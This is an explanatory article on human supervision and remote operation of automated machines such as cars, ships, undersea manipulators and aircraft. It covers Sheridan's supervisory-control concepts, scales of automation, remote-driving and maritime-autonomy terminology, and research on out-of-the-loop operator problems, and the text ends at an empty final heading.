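# Supervisory and televisory control: how functional and physical distance from a machine change the operator's job

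## Background: manual, supervisory and remote control

In supervisory control, a machine runs a task from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. In televisory control, the person is physically away from the machine, and perceives it and acts on it only through a communication link. Supervisory control puts functional distance between the person and the work, while televisory control puts physical distance between them. Someone supervising a chemical plant may sit fifty metres from the reactor and touch no controls for an hour, while someone flying an undersea robot from the deck of a ship may steer it continuously. "Supervisory control" is a standard engineering term, in use since the 1960s. "Televisory", which replaces the Latin *super* ("over") with the Greek *tele* ("far"), is rare, and most engineers would write "teleoperation" or "remote operation"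 instead.

### One task, four operators

Driving a car can serve as the common example. In an ordinary car, the driver performs all of what J3016, the driving-automation standard of the engineering body SAE International, calls the dynamic driving task. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) lists the parts of this task under the standard: detecting objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, steering, controlling speed, and making the car conspicuous with its lights.

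If the driver stays in the same seat but software steers and holds the speed, the driver's job is to watch the road and the system, and to take over when something goes wrong.

The driver can also work from an office with a steering wheel, pedals and screens. Cameras on the car supply the view, and a mobile network carries the driver's inputs back to the car. J3016 defines this remote driving as performing part or all of the driving task in real time from another place.

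In remote assistance, a person in an office helps a self-driving car without steering it. When the car meets something its software cannot resolve, such as roadworks across its lane, it sends a request. The person supplies a path round the obstruction or a new goal, and the car carries it out. Because the car does the driving throughout, the person has no real-time deadline.

The driver who watches from the seat is a supervisory controller, the office driver is a televisory one, and the adviser is both. The arrangement can change during a trip. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a car at level 4 of the SAE scale (able to bring itself to a safe stop if its system fails) stays at level 4 while it receives advice, but drops to level 1 or 2 if a remote driver has to take over. They found it unclear how to classify some remote help, such as telling the car that an object is a plastic bag. This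 resembles advice, but recognising objects is part of the driving task, which the car must perform itself.

### The control loop

Manual, supervisory and remote control all involve a loop between an operator and a machine. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air-defence crews, diagrams this loop with the person on one side and the machine on the other. Displays show the state of the machine and its surroundings. The operator reads them, works out what is happening, decides what to do, and moves a control. The machine responds, and the displays change. The loop is "closed" because following the arrows from any point on the diagram leads back to that point.

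A driver keeping to 100 km/h on a hilly road repeats this loop constantly, reading the speedometer, noticing that the car has slowed, pressing the pedal and watching the needle rise. The returning information is feedback. A driver who pressed the pedal with eyes shut would be acting open-loop. Cruise control gives the speed loop to a machine, which measures the speed and adjusts the engine far more often than a person would. The driver keeps a slower outer loop of choosing a speed, looking at the traffic and choosing another.

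Physical distance, by contrast, means that information reaches the operator and commands return to the machine over a link, whoever or whatever closes the loop. The link adds latency, which is the time between an event at the machine and its display to the operator, plus the time before the operator's command takes effect. An operator who reacts to something on the screen has to wait for both. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late and the command takes another 0.1 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about eight metres during those delays, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver is reacting. Such delays make continuous control harder, and the idea of supervisory control arose from this problem.

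### An answer to delayed signals

Remote handling predates the computers that now assist it. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates the first modern equipment to about 1945, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms for working with radioactive material. The operator stood outside a sealed "hot cell" and moved a master arm, and a linkage made a slave arm inside the cell copy the movement. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkage, and closed-circuit television replaced the direct view, so the operator could be any distance away.

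A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and as long to return, so an operator on Earth controlling a machine there sees the result of each action at least two and a half seconds later. In a laboratory study, *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleague W. R. Ferrell measured how long people took to complete a simple handling task when the signal was delayed. They reported that in some circumstances they could predict this time from measures that did not depend on the delay. According to Sheridan, Surveyor, an early lunar craft controlled from Earth, later made the difficulty clear on a real mission.

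In October 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a way to work around the delay in controlling a distant manipulator. They observed that existing manipulators covered short distances and that people could work them in real time. A manipulator on the Moon would have to cope with both the delay and surroundings that its operator could not observe directly. They proposed putting a computer-controlled unit at the far end that could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. The term "supervisory control" was already in use at MIT. McCandlish (1967) had used it that April in the title *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*.

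Supervisory control started as a remedy for physical distance, but Sheridan notes that it soon proved useful even without a delay in the channel, wherever avoiding a collision or a dropped object required a faster reaction than a distant person could manage. He also states that the subordinate machine need not be remote. By 1976 the idea had its own conference volume, *Monitoring Behavior and Supervisory Control*, which included *The Model Supervisor Dilemma* (Singleton, 1976).

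### Sheridan's definition

The fullest early statement of supervisory control is in Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a workshop that the US National Research Council held the year before. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more intelligent the staff, the less the supervisor has to be involved.

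The workshop defined supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through its own sensors and actuators. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn raw data into integrated displays, or a short command into many detailed movements, even if it never checks the result.

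Unscrewing a nut with an undersea arm shows the difference between direct control and the two senses of supervisory control. Under direct control, the operator guides every turn. Under supervisory control in the strict sense, the operator places the gripper on the nut and leaves a small program to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm's sensors register strong resistance to the pull, the nut is still on its thread, and the arm lets go, returns and turns again. The arm does this test itself, using the operator's rule. Under supervisory control in the broad sense only, the computer would convert "turn half a circle" into joint movements and carry them out whether or not a nut was there. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that the two kinds of supervisory control can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer and may not know which kind of machine is at work. The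 warning seems important because the two kinds will fail in different ways.

A supervisory system can be as simple as an elevator whose operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

### Five functions and two computers

What does the person do all day? Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle of five functions:

- **Plan:** decide what the machine should do, and set subgoals.
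- **Teach:** put the plan into the computer as instructions. (The workshop's word is "instruct".)
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
- **Learn:** draw on experience to plan better next time.

The supervisor's tasks run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a short inner loop. Intervening leads back to teaching over a longer interval, and learning leads back to planning over a longer one still. Compared with a manual operator, the supervisor acts intermittently and relies more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives a slightly different list, with a sixth item for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. The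 addition is reasonable because a supervisor has to notice a failure before intervening.

Noticing depends on situation awareness, a term from human-factors research. Hawley and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's three-part definition: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. For example, a driver sees brake lights, realises that they mark the end of a queue, and expects the van behind to stop late. Someone can have all the data on a screen and still not understand what it means or what is likely to happen next. Hawley and colleagues add that automation does not remove the need for situation awareness, and that poor automation can make it harder to keep.

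Sheridan places two computers between the supervisor and the work. The human-interactive computer is located with the supervisor, accepts commands in terms natural to a person, and displays results and advice. The task-interactive computer is located with the machine and closes the fast control loop through the machine's sensors and actuators. One human-interactive computer may serve many task-interactive ones, for example when a single control station coordinates several automatic subsystems.

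Sheridan describes the delay or shortage of bandwidth as typically falling between the two computers. The fast loop stays beyond this gap, next to the task, and only the slower traffic of goals and reports has to cross it. A delay of several seconds would hold up the order to start removing the nut and the report that it is off, but not the arm's own response to the pull. Sheridan gives two separate causes for the gap. Telecommunications have physical limits, and the supervisor's station divides its time among several machines, so each has to wait its turn. Because of the second cause, even a machine in the next room can be cut off from its supervisor for a while.

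### The ten-level scale

In 1978 the same line of work produced the best-known scale of automation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and of their manipulators and sensors. Neither fully autonomous devices nor "the understanding to build such devices" existed yet, according to a passage quoted by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy, and set out the steps between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Later writers usually condense the steps roughly as follows.

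| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Acts after allowing a limited time for a veto | Objecting in time |
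| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Following what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Knowing to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects that | Depending on its reports |
| 10 | Selects and acts without reference to the person | Nothing |

The scale has been used more widely than its makers planned. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the subject, it was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, rather than to guide design. The original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers applied it to whole missions and whole teams, and they quote Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people took it. They also doubt that the levels are truly in order. A computer that filters the options, when the person has no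 other way to find out what they were, may hold more power than one that picks from a list the person can see. These criticisms seem right, and they count against giving a complicated system a single number, but the scale is still useful for describing who does what at one decision.

The levels do not depend on where the operator is. An operator who approves each action at level 5 might be in the cockpit or on another continent.

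### Words for remote work

Separate terms describe control at a distance, and Sheridan's definitions are again the usual ones. Teleoperation is the extension of a person's ability to sense and manipulate to a remote location. Telepresence is the ideal in which information from the remote site is so full and natural that the operator feels physically present there. Telerobotics is teleoperation in which the person acts as a supervisor, giving goals, plans and constraints to a machine that carries out the task with the help of its own sensors.

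In *Comments on Telepresence and Supervisory Control*, a reply to Sheridan's paper, Bejczy writes that telepresence is meant to relieve the operator's sense of remoteness, while supervisory control is meant to spare the operator from coordinating every actuator. A two-armed machine has at least fourteen. In Bejczy's view, both approaches change the operator's job, but neither eliminates the operator.

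"Teleoperation" has since come to cover many levels of control. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) uses it for sending a vehicle steering angles and speeds, whole trajectories, or high-level instructions for particular driving functions. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a similar range for shore centres that oversee autonomous ships. Its operating modes include instructing an entire fleet, deciding one ship's route or speed in cooperation with its automation, and controlling a ship directly by overriding the automation. A reader who learns that someone "teleoperates" a ship therefore knows where that person is, but very little about how much of the work the person does. "Televisory" also refers only to physical separation, which is useful here because it leaves the division of labour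 to be stated separately.

The word "teleoperator" can also be confusing in older texts. Sheridan uses it for the machine, but it once meant the human, and the robot was called the "telefactor", according to the website *Robotics Through Science Fiction*.

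## Functional distance and physical distance told apart

Functional distance is how much of a task the machine performs without the person, and how rarely it needs the person's input. Physical distance is how far the person is from the machine. It matters because the person loses sensations, the link adds delay, and the machine is harder to reach. Engineers and regulators use words like "autonomous" and "remote" in several senses, so it is safer to judge either distance by what the machine and the person do.

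### Measuring functional distance

One measure is how much of the control loop the machine closes. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, divide the work of a self-driving car into sensing, planning and acting, and review six ways in which a distant operator can replace or adjust parts of it:

- Direct control: the operator steers and brakes, and the car carries out the commands.
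- Shared control: the operator steers and brakes, but the car overrides a command that would lead to a collision.
- Trajectory guidance: the operator specifies a path and a speed, and the car follows them.
- Waypoint guidance: the operator clicks points on a map or camera image, and the car plans its own movement along them, deviating where its sensors give it reason to.
- Interactive path planning: the car works out several possible paths, and the operator picks one.
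- Perception modification: the operator draws an outline round something the car has misjudged and marks the area as clear, and the car does the rest.

The car's share of the work tends to grow down the list, but the order is not strict. For example, shared control requires a car that can detect obstacles, while trajectory guidance doesn't because the operator does all the looking and planning.

The usual interval between human inputs is easier to measure, but a long one can mean two different things. A driver with lane-keeping may touch nothing for ten minutes and still have to watch the road for all ten. Someone who advises robotaxis on request may also do nothing for ten minutes, and can spend them on something else. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, a paper on autonomous ships, separate these cases with two times. T_DL is the minimum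 time for which the automation can look ahead and reliably predict that it will not need the operator. T_MR is the maximum time the operator needs to understand the situation and take control safely. The operator can turn to other things only while

T_DL > T_MR.

If the automation can steer but cannot predict how long it can keep doing so, T_DL is unknown, and the operator has to keep watching even if there is rarely anything to do.

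Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that autonomy has no levels, because at any moment an operator either can leave a function to the machine or cannot. In their example, a ship's autopilot is autonomous on a stretch of sea that the operator knows to be empty. Among obstacles it is only automatic, since someone has to keep checking that its course is safe. It becomes autonomous again if a radar can raise the alarm early enough. This seems right about one function at one moment, but there is still a scale, because T_DL is a quantity. The function counts as autonomous whether the operator can safely ignore it for two minutes or for two days, but the operator's job is very different in the two cases.

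It also matters what the machine does if the person does nothing, as with levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, reproduce a scale for uncrewed ships with a similar pair of steps. A "directed" ship turns only with permission, while a "delegated" one turns unless the operator objects in time. The two ships might follow the same track all day under an attentive operator, but if the operator faints, only the delegated ship turns. Some machines stop when the operator sends nothing. In one version of trajectory guidance that Majstorović and colleagues describe, the operator sends the car a few metres of path at a time, and the car halts at the end of a segment if the next has not arrived.

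Operator roles also differ in whether the human or the machine has to notice that something is wrong. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, distinguishes a supervisor, who must step in even when the machine has not asked for help, from a "decider", who waits for the machine to ask a question, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. The decider is at a greater functional distance, but this arrangement works only as well as the machine can recognise when it needs help.

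These measures can give conflicting results. A car that plans its whole trip but waits for approval at every junction closes most of the control loop itself, needs a person every minute or so, and stands still without one. An average of the three would be of very little use to an engineer, so it is better to state them separately.

### Measuring physical distance

A ship's officer on the bridge feels the hull roll, hears the engine change note and can smell smoke. An officer ashore has only what the ship's sensors detect and the displays reproduce. One measure of physical distance is which senses the link does not carry. Latency and bandwidth (the amount of data the link can carry per second) are two more. They vary separately, so a sharp picture may still arrive late. The last measure is reach, meaning whether anyone can get to the machine, and how soon. Koopman counts people as on-site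 if they can use the machine's physical controls because they are in or near it, or can travel to it.

Physical distance in kilometres predicts none of these measures well. Operators lose much of the sensation of the machine within the first few metres. An engineer who moves from the engine room to a soundproofed control room next door loses the heat, the smell and most of the vibration. Moving that control room to another country would take away little more.

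Delay depends on what carries the signal and the route it takes. Seawater absorbs radio waves, so an undersea vehicle without a cable usually communicates by sound, which travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres a second. A command to a vehicle three kilometres down takes two seconds to arrive, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon. The same command sent through an optical-fibre tether takes about fifteen millionths of a second. A link through a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometres up, adds about half a second to every exchange, even if the operator and machine are on the same street. A direct fibre cable 5,000 kilometres long adds only about a twentieth of a second. Some delay is unrelated to distance or route, because the systems also need time to process the ship's sensor data, as Lynch and colleagues note.

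An operator on board a ship can be functionally further from it than one ashore. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator in a shore control centre could take over safely in less than a minute. They compare this with a crew asleep on board during a night passage, who might need twenty minutes. At 12 knots a ship covers four nautical miles in twenty minutes and a fifth of a nautical mile in one. Automation that has to wake a sleeping officer must therefore predict trouble about twenty times further ahead than automation that alerts someone on watch ashore. The one-minute figure is an estimate based partly on experiments in which car drivers took over in about seven seconds, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

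Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that an operator's location affects only this response time and has no place in a definition of autonomy. The point about the definition is convincing, but location affects more than response time, because people on a ship do more than take over the controls. A shore operator may learn of a jammed valve within seconds and still be unable to free it. Rødseth and Wennersberg expect that, after a serious failure, people will usually have to restore the ship's functions or salvage it. Response time summarizes latency and attention well, but the operator's ability to physically reach the equipment needs to be described separately.

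### Four combinations

Since each distance can be small or large, there are four basic combinations.

| | Small physical distance | Large physical distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Small functional distance** | Driver of an ordinary car | Pilot of a tethered undersea robot |
| **Large functional distance** | Airline pilot with the autopilot on | Supervisor ashore of a ship that navigates itself |

The driver and the undersea pilot do similar work, since both steer from moment to moment and correct each error as they see it. But the undersea pilot sees through a camera, does not feel the current, and cannot get out to free a snagged arm. The airline pilot and the ship's supervisor also do similar work, since each sets a course, watches and occasionally intervenes. But the airline pilot feels turbulence and has the controls within arm's reach, while the supervisor ashore has neither advantage.

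People can change cells during a shift. An airline pilot who switches off the autopilot to land moves up a row without leaving the seat. So does a supervisor ashore who takes direct control of the ship to bring it into harbour.

An operator belongs in the right-hand column if there is a loss on one or more of the four measures, and a wire alone does not cause one. The airline pilot therefore does not belong there, even though the pilot's stick on many modern airliners sends electrical signals to computers instead of pulling cables. This electrical link removes little sensation, adds hardly any delay and leaves the pilot sitting in the aircraft.

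### Hard cases

In a typical robotic operation, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient, looks at a magnified picture from a camera inside the body and moves a pair of handles. Instruments in the patient copy the movements, and stay still when the surgeon's hands do. Functional distance is therefore very small. Physical distance is also small in latency, bandwidth and reach, because the cable is short and the surgeon can walk to the operating table. It is considerable in sensation, because many surgical robots transmit little or no sense of touch. The surgeon barely belongs in the same category as the undersea pilot. Moving the console to another city would add delay and put the patient out of the surgeon's reach, but it would not reduce the surgeon's sense of touch any further.

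Operators in the control room of a nuclear power station seem best described as supervisory controllers who are on the spot for most purposes. On a literal reading of the definition, their work would be televisory control, because they may be a short walk from the reactor but know it only through instruments, and radiation keeps everyone away from the core while it runs. Measuring physical and functional distance separately supports the more moderate description. Readings arrive without noticeable delay, and staff can walk to many of the pumps and valves to look and listen, though not to the core, so physical distance varies across the plant. Functional distance is large in normal running, when automatic systems hold the plant steady, and other systems will shut the reactor down if certain readings pass their limits, whether or not anyone acts.

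A Mars rover is physically remote on every measure. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes each way, the link is narrow, and nobody can go there. Its functional distance is less obvious. Controllers usually send instructions about once a Martian day, and the rover closes the fast control loop itself, since it can steer round rocks as it drives. But if no new plan arrives, it mostly waits. The long gap between inputs is due more to the planet's distance and the communication schedule than to the rover's ability to manage without people. A long gap is good evidence of autonomy only where the operator could have intervened more often.

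All three measures of functional distance apply unchanged to software agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks such as searching databases or writing other programs. An agent that works for an hour and then reports back can be at a large functional distance from its user. Most of the physical measures do not apply, because an agent has no body and standing beside the computer that runs it would not let the user see or hear any more of its work. A delay of a fifth of a second also makes no difference to an hour's task. The user may still have something like reach if they can stop the program or withdraw its passwords, but that depends on permissions and has little to do with place. If the agent operates a machine, the physical distance between the person and the machine matters again.

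### Supervision from afar

The obvious objection to contrasting supervisory with televisory control is that an operator can do both at once. In Sheridan's telerobotics, a person supervises a machine from another place. If the classic example of supervisory control is also remote control, it makes little sense to ask which of the two an operator does.

This objection rules out sorting operators into two types, but it does not affect the two distances, which are scales, and a person can be far along both. Koopman's scheme for self-driving cars and other robots has this structure, with six roles that each have an on-site and a remote version. Besides the supervisor and the decider, the roles are the operator, who continuously controls some part of the movement; the responder, who deals with crashes and stuck vehicles; the person on standby; and the maintainer. A supervisor may sit in the driver's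 seat with a foot near the brake, or in a data centre with an emergency stop button. Koopman also counts a supervisor in a chase vehicle as remote, although that person may be only metres behind, which fits the view that metres are a poor measure.

Functional and physical distance affect each other in practice. A remote maintainer can diagnose a warning light or switch on a spare component, but cannot change a tyre. Communication delay is also a reason to hand more of the task to the machine, as Ferrell and Sheridan proposed for the Moon. The two distances are still distinct, and an engineer who wants to improve an operator's job needs to know which one is causing the trouble. A faster link will not help a supervisor who has stopped paying attention, and more frequent tasks will not restore a missing sense of touch.

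### Names for remote work on the road

Classifications of remote road operation mostly distinguish jobs by functional distance, because all the operators they cover are already physically remote. Their terms overlap, and the same label can refer to different jobs. Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024, *Cognition, Technology & Work*) propose four roles: remote monitoring, assistance, management and driving. The table lists these alongside the two terms in the SAE's J3016 standard and the taxonomy of Bogdoll and colleagues.

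| What the remote person does | SAE J3016 | Parr and colleagues | Bogdoll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the car | No separate term | Remote monitoring | Remote monitoring (level 0) |
| Helps passengers or recovery crews | Outside its two terms | Remote assistance | Remote management |
| Tells the car how to proceed | Remote assistance | Remote management | Remote assistance (levels 3 to 5) |
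| Steers and brakes | Remote driving | Remote driving | Remote driving (levels 1 and 2) |

"Remote assistance" can mean telling a passenger how long a flat tyre will take to fix, or telling the car which way to go round a lorry. Sources that use "remote assistance" for one of these tasks use "remote management" for the other. Only "remote driving" has a fairly stable meaning, although a 2020 document of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe calls it "remote control". Whether a task is labelled assistance or driving can affect who is answerable for a crash. Here, "remote assistance" has the meaning given in the SAE standard.

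Parr and colleagues based their four roles on three from earlier work, and added monitoring because people have to perceive and anticipate a problem before they can decide what to do about it. They think of the roles as skills that one operator might use at different times in a shift. To see how often each would come up, they drew step-by-step diagrams of eight situations, including bad weather, a collision and a passenger's medical emergency, and revised them after two other specialists drew their own versions. Of the 83 remote tasks in the diagrams, 57 are management, 23 are assistance, two are driving and one is monitoring.

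The low count is limited evidence that remote driving will be rare. The tasks come from diagrams of imagined events, and Parr and colleagues acknowledge that the count ignores how long each task lasts and how much it matters. Their definition also reserves remote driving for cases where the other kinds of help have failed, so a low count was likely. The figures are more useful as a reminder that a remote operator's job includes a lot of talking to passengers, recovery crews and emergency services, which studies of steering wheels and video screens leave out.

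The taxonomy of Bogdoll and colleagues is finer. At level 1 a remote driver steers and brakes unaided, and at level 2 the car's software can adjust the driver's inputs to avoid a collision. At level 3 the operator helps the car interpret what it has detected, such as a hand gesture. At level 4 the operator sets goals or waypoints, and at level 5 the operator only authorises an option the car has proposed. Higher levels require a more intelligent car, and so functional distance increases with level. Parr and colleagues rank their roles in the opposite direction, by the operator's influence over the car, with driving at the top.

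Level 0, pure monitoring, fits badly at the bottom of the scale because it covers anyone who receives data from the car and sends nothing back. That could be a technician glancing at the diagnostics of a car that needs no help, or a standby driver who must be ready to take over at any moment. These two are at very different functional distances from the car, which suggests that placing people on the scale requires considering their obligation to watch as well as the kind of input they give.

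Some scales include the operator's location without much harm. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) summarises a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that has four levels for unmanned systems. The framework defines one of them, remote control, as continuous control by an operator who is off the vehicle. Nobody is aboard an unmanned vehicle, so this requirement excludes no one. Many ships with automated systems carry crews, however, and for them combining location with level of control in one scale causes confusion.

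### The four degrees of ship autonomy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorted "maritime autonomous surface ships", or MASS, into four degrees when it reviewed whether its existing rules could apply to them. At degree one, seafarers on board work with automated systems and decision aids. At degree two, the ship is controlled remotely, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, the operator is in another location and "there are no seafarers on board", as IMO's *Autonomous shipping* puts it. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself.

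These degrees combine two scales, where the people are and how much the machine does. Control moves off the ship between degrees one and two, and the crew leaves between two and three. Only the step to degree four concerns how much the machine does, and the definition of that degree does not settle whether anyone is on board. A ship that steers itself across an ocean while its crew sleeps therefore has no clear place among the degrees. In functional terms, according to Lynch and colleagues, a ship at degree three could operate anywhere from direct human control to autonomous operation with no human involvement.

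Maritime researchers have pointed out this mixture for years. *Learning to Swim* (2021) observes that the IMO's levels combine the manning of the ship with the mode of control. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* suggests describing a ship by the complexity of its operation, its degree of automation and the presence of operators, with separate entries for responsibility on board and ashore. Rødseth (2022), in *Levels of autonomy for ships*, sets the degree of automation against the degree of human control in a matrix, but then reduces it to a single set of levels according to where the crew would probably be. People who have to organise ships seem to want one list, even when they know it combines two different things.

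The IMO's four degrees suited their first purpose, which was to review existing rules. A rule that requires a lookout on the bridge stops making sense once nobody is on board, whoever or whatever is steering, so the reviewers had good reason to ask where the crew was. The degrees caused trouble when people used them to describe how autonomous a ship is.

The IMO's later *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code for cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026, does not define the four degrees. Instead, a ship's documents should identify, for each mode of operation, which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which people or programs perform them, who or what supervises them, and whether those people and programs are on board or elsewhere. This separates the division of labour from location for each function. The separation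 matters because a general description can leave out these details. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis writes that the container ship Yara Birkeland has operated "under human supervision since 2022", which describes roughly what the people do, but not where they are or which functions they supervise.

In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, Shahbakhsh (2026) argues that the industry should drop the older language. One function on a ship may be autonomous while another is under remote control and a third needs people on board, and the arrangement can change during a voyage with the weather, traffic or connection quality. The argument is sound, but the Code still partly reflects the older thinking. Its definition of "modes of operation" presents "autonomous or remotely-operated" as alternatives, as though a function that runs itself could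 not also have a supervisor ashore.

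## What happens when the machine does the task and the operator watches

When a machine runs a task well, its supervisor has little to do and so detects faults later than someone doing the task would. The supervisor also takes over less well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it arises even when the operator sits inside the machine with every control in reach. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) attributes it to lapses of attention, too much trust in the computer, lost situation awareness and the decay of manual skill. Confusion about the machine's mode is a separate problem, because it can mislead even an operator who is paying attention.

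### How watchers lose track

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied a task modelled on the work of wartime radar operators, who watched a screen for occasional blips. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019), a survey of research on supervision, reports that people missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they had clear instructions and were motivated to do well. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, usually sets in within half an hour. In a simulator study that the survey describes, drivers also found partial automation, which they had to supervise continuously, more exhausting than driving by hand or using a more capable system.

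People have less reason to watch a machine they trust. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 hours on average, and its owner drives 300 hours a year. About three owners in four would see no such mistake in a year. That would give them good reason to think the system reliable, but it would do little to show whether it fails every 1,000 hours or every 100,000. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of an airliner taking off from Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on to catch such an omission did not work.

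An attentive operator can still misread what the machine is doing. On some airliners, one knob sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, so "33" can mean a descent at 3.3 degrees or a much steeper one at 3,300 feet a minute. Investigators thought the crew of an Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 had probably confused the two. Cars have a milder version of the problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, note that pressing the accelerator may override the automation or switch it off, depending on the car. A driver who presses it in an unfamiliar car may then wrongly believe that the software is still controlling the speed.

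Operators also lose information when they stop acting. Someone who steers by hand makes constant small corrections and learns from each one how the machine is responding. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not notice the problem. When the compensation ended, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side long before it stalled.

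Recovering from such a failure takes manual skill, which the operator may not have used for months. As Cabrall and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 the irony that designers automate a task because people make mistakes at it, then leave people to supervise the automation, where they can be expected to make mistakes again.

### Minutes and months

Some of these effects appear within a single drive or shift. Attention can fall within half an hour, the operator's mental picture of the situation can become outdated in the time it takes to read a message, and the machine's mode can change in an instant. A break or a careful look at the displays may correct these problems almost as quickly. Overtrust tends to build up over weeks or months of trouble-free use, and manual skill fades over months without practice. Even a rested, attentive operator can have both problems.

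Most experiments are short, which limits what they can show about effects that develop slowly. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, drivers received nine requests to take over, each between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. This design is well suited to measuring how people switch from another task to driving, but not what happens after an hour of boredom or a year of uneventful commuting. Experimenters also usually let participants practise just beforehand, so their manual skills are fresh. Laboratory results may therefore understate the slow effects, although long experience could also help people if it teaches them where a system tends to fail.

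### Gains and costs in the laboratory

Automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it can make one part of a job harder while making another easier.

Kaber and Endsley tested this with their own ten-level scale. It divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and each level assigns these functions to the person, the computer or both. At level 3, "batch processing", the person makes the plans and the computer carries them out. At level 9, which they call "supervisory control", the person's only role is to share the monitoring with the computer.

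Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times for a minute, leaving the student in manual control. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked about the state of the task and what would happen next.

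Automation helped, since the students let the most boxes reach the deadline under fully manual control. They dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped only to carry out a plan and to monitor. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to devise the strategy, possibly because this overloaded them. Intermediate automation therefore covers arrangements with quite different results, and operators can do worse when the computer is involved in every decision than when it only carries out their instructions.

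*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested 12 pilots with between just under 100 and 5,500 hours of flying experience. In a simulator, they kept an aircraft on a marked path, watched five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings, and attacked targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks by hand. In the fully automated condition, the computer found and identified each target and fired. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to fire.

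The pilots flew most accurately under full automation, less accurately under partial automation, and least accurately under manual control. They responded to abnormal lights and gauges faster under partial automation, in an average of 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 under full automation, but neither differed significantly from manual control. Their workload ratings did not differ either. Hancock had expected full automation to feel more demanding, since the pilots were still responsible for weapons they no longer controlled, and thought the trials might have been too short to show this.

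Hancock concludes that pilots should keep the final decision to fire. There may be good reasons for that, but a half-second difference among 12 people is not a strong one, particularly since the same pilots steered better when they didn't have to make the decision. The automated trials also lasted only six minutes, with about one target a minute, and the pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. In the fully automated trial, the pilots together missed only one of the mistakes the computer was set up to make. People who watch for a whole shift and don't have to report a count afterwards may do much worse.

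### How quickly drivers take over

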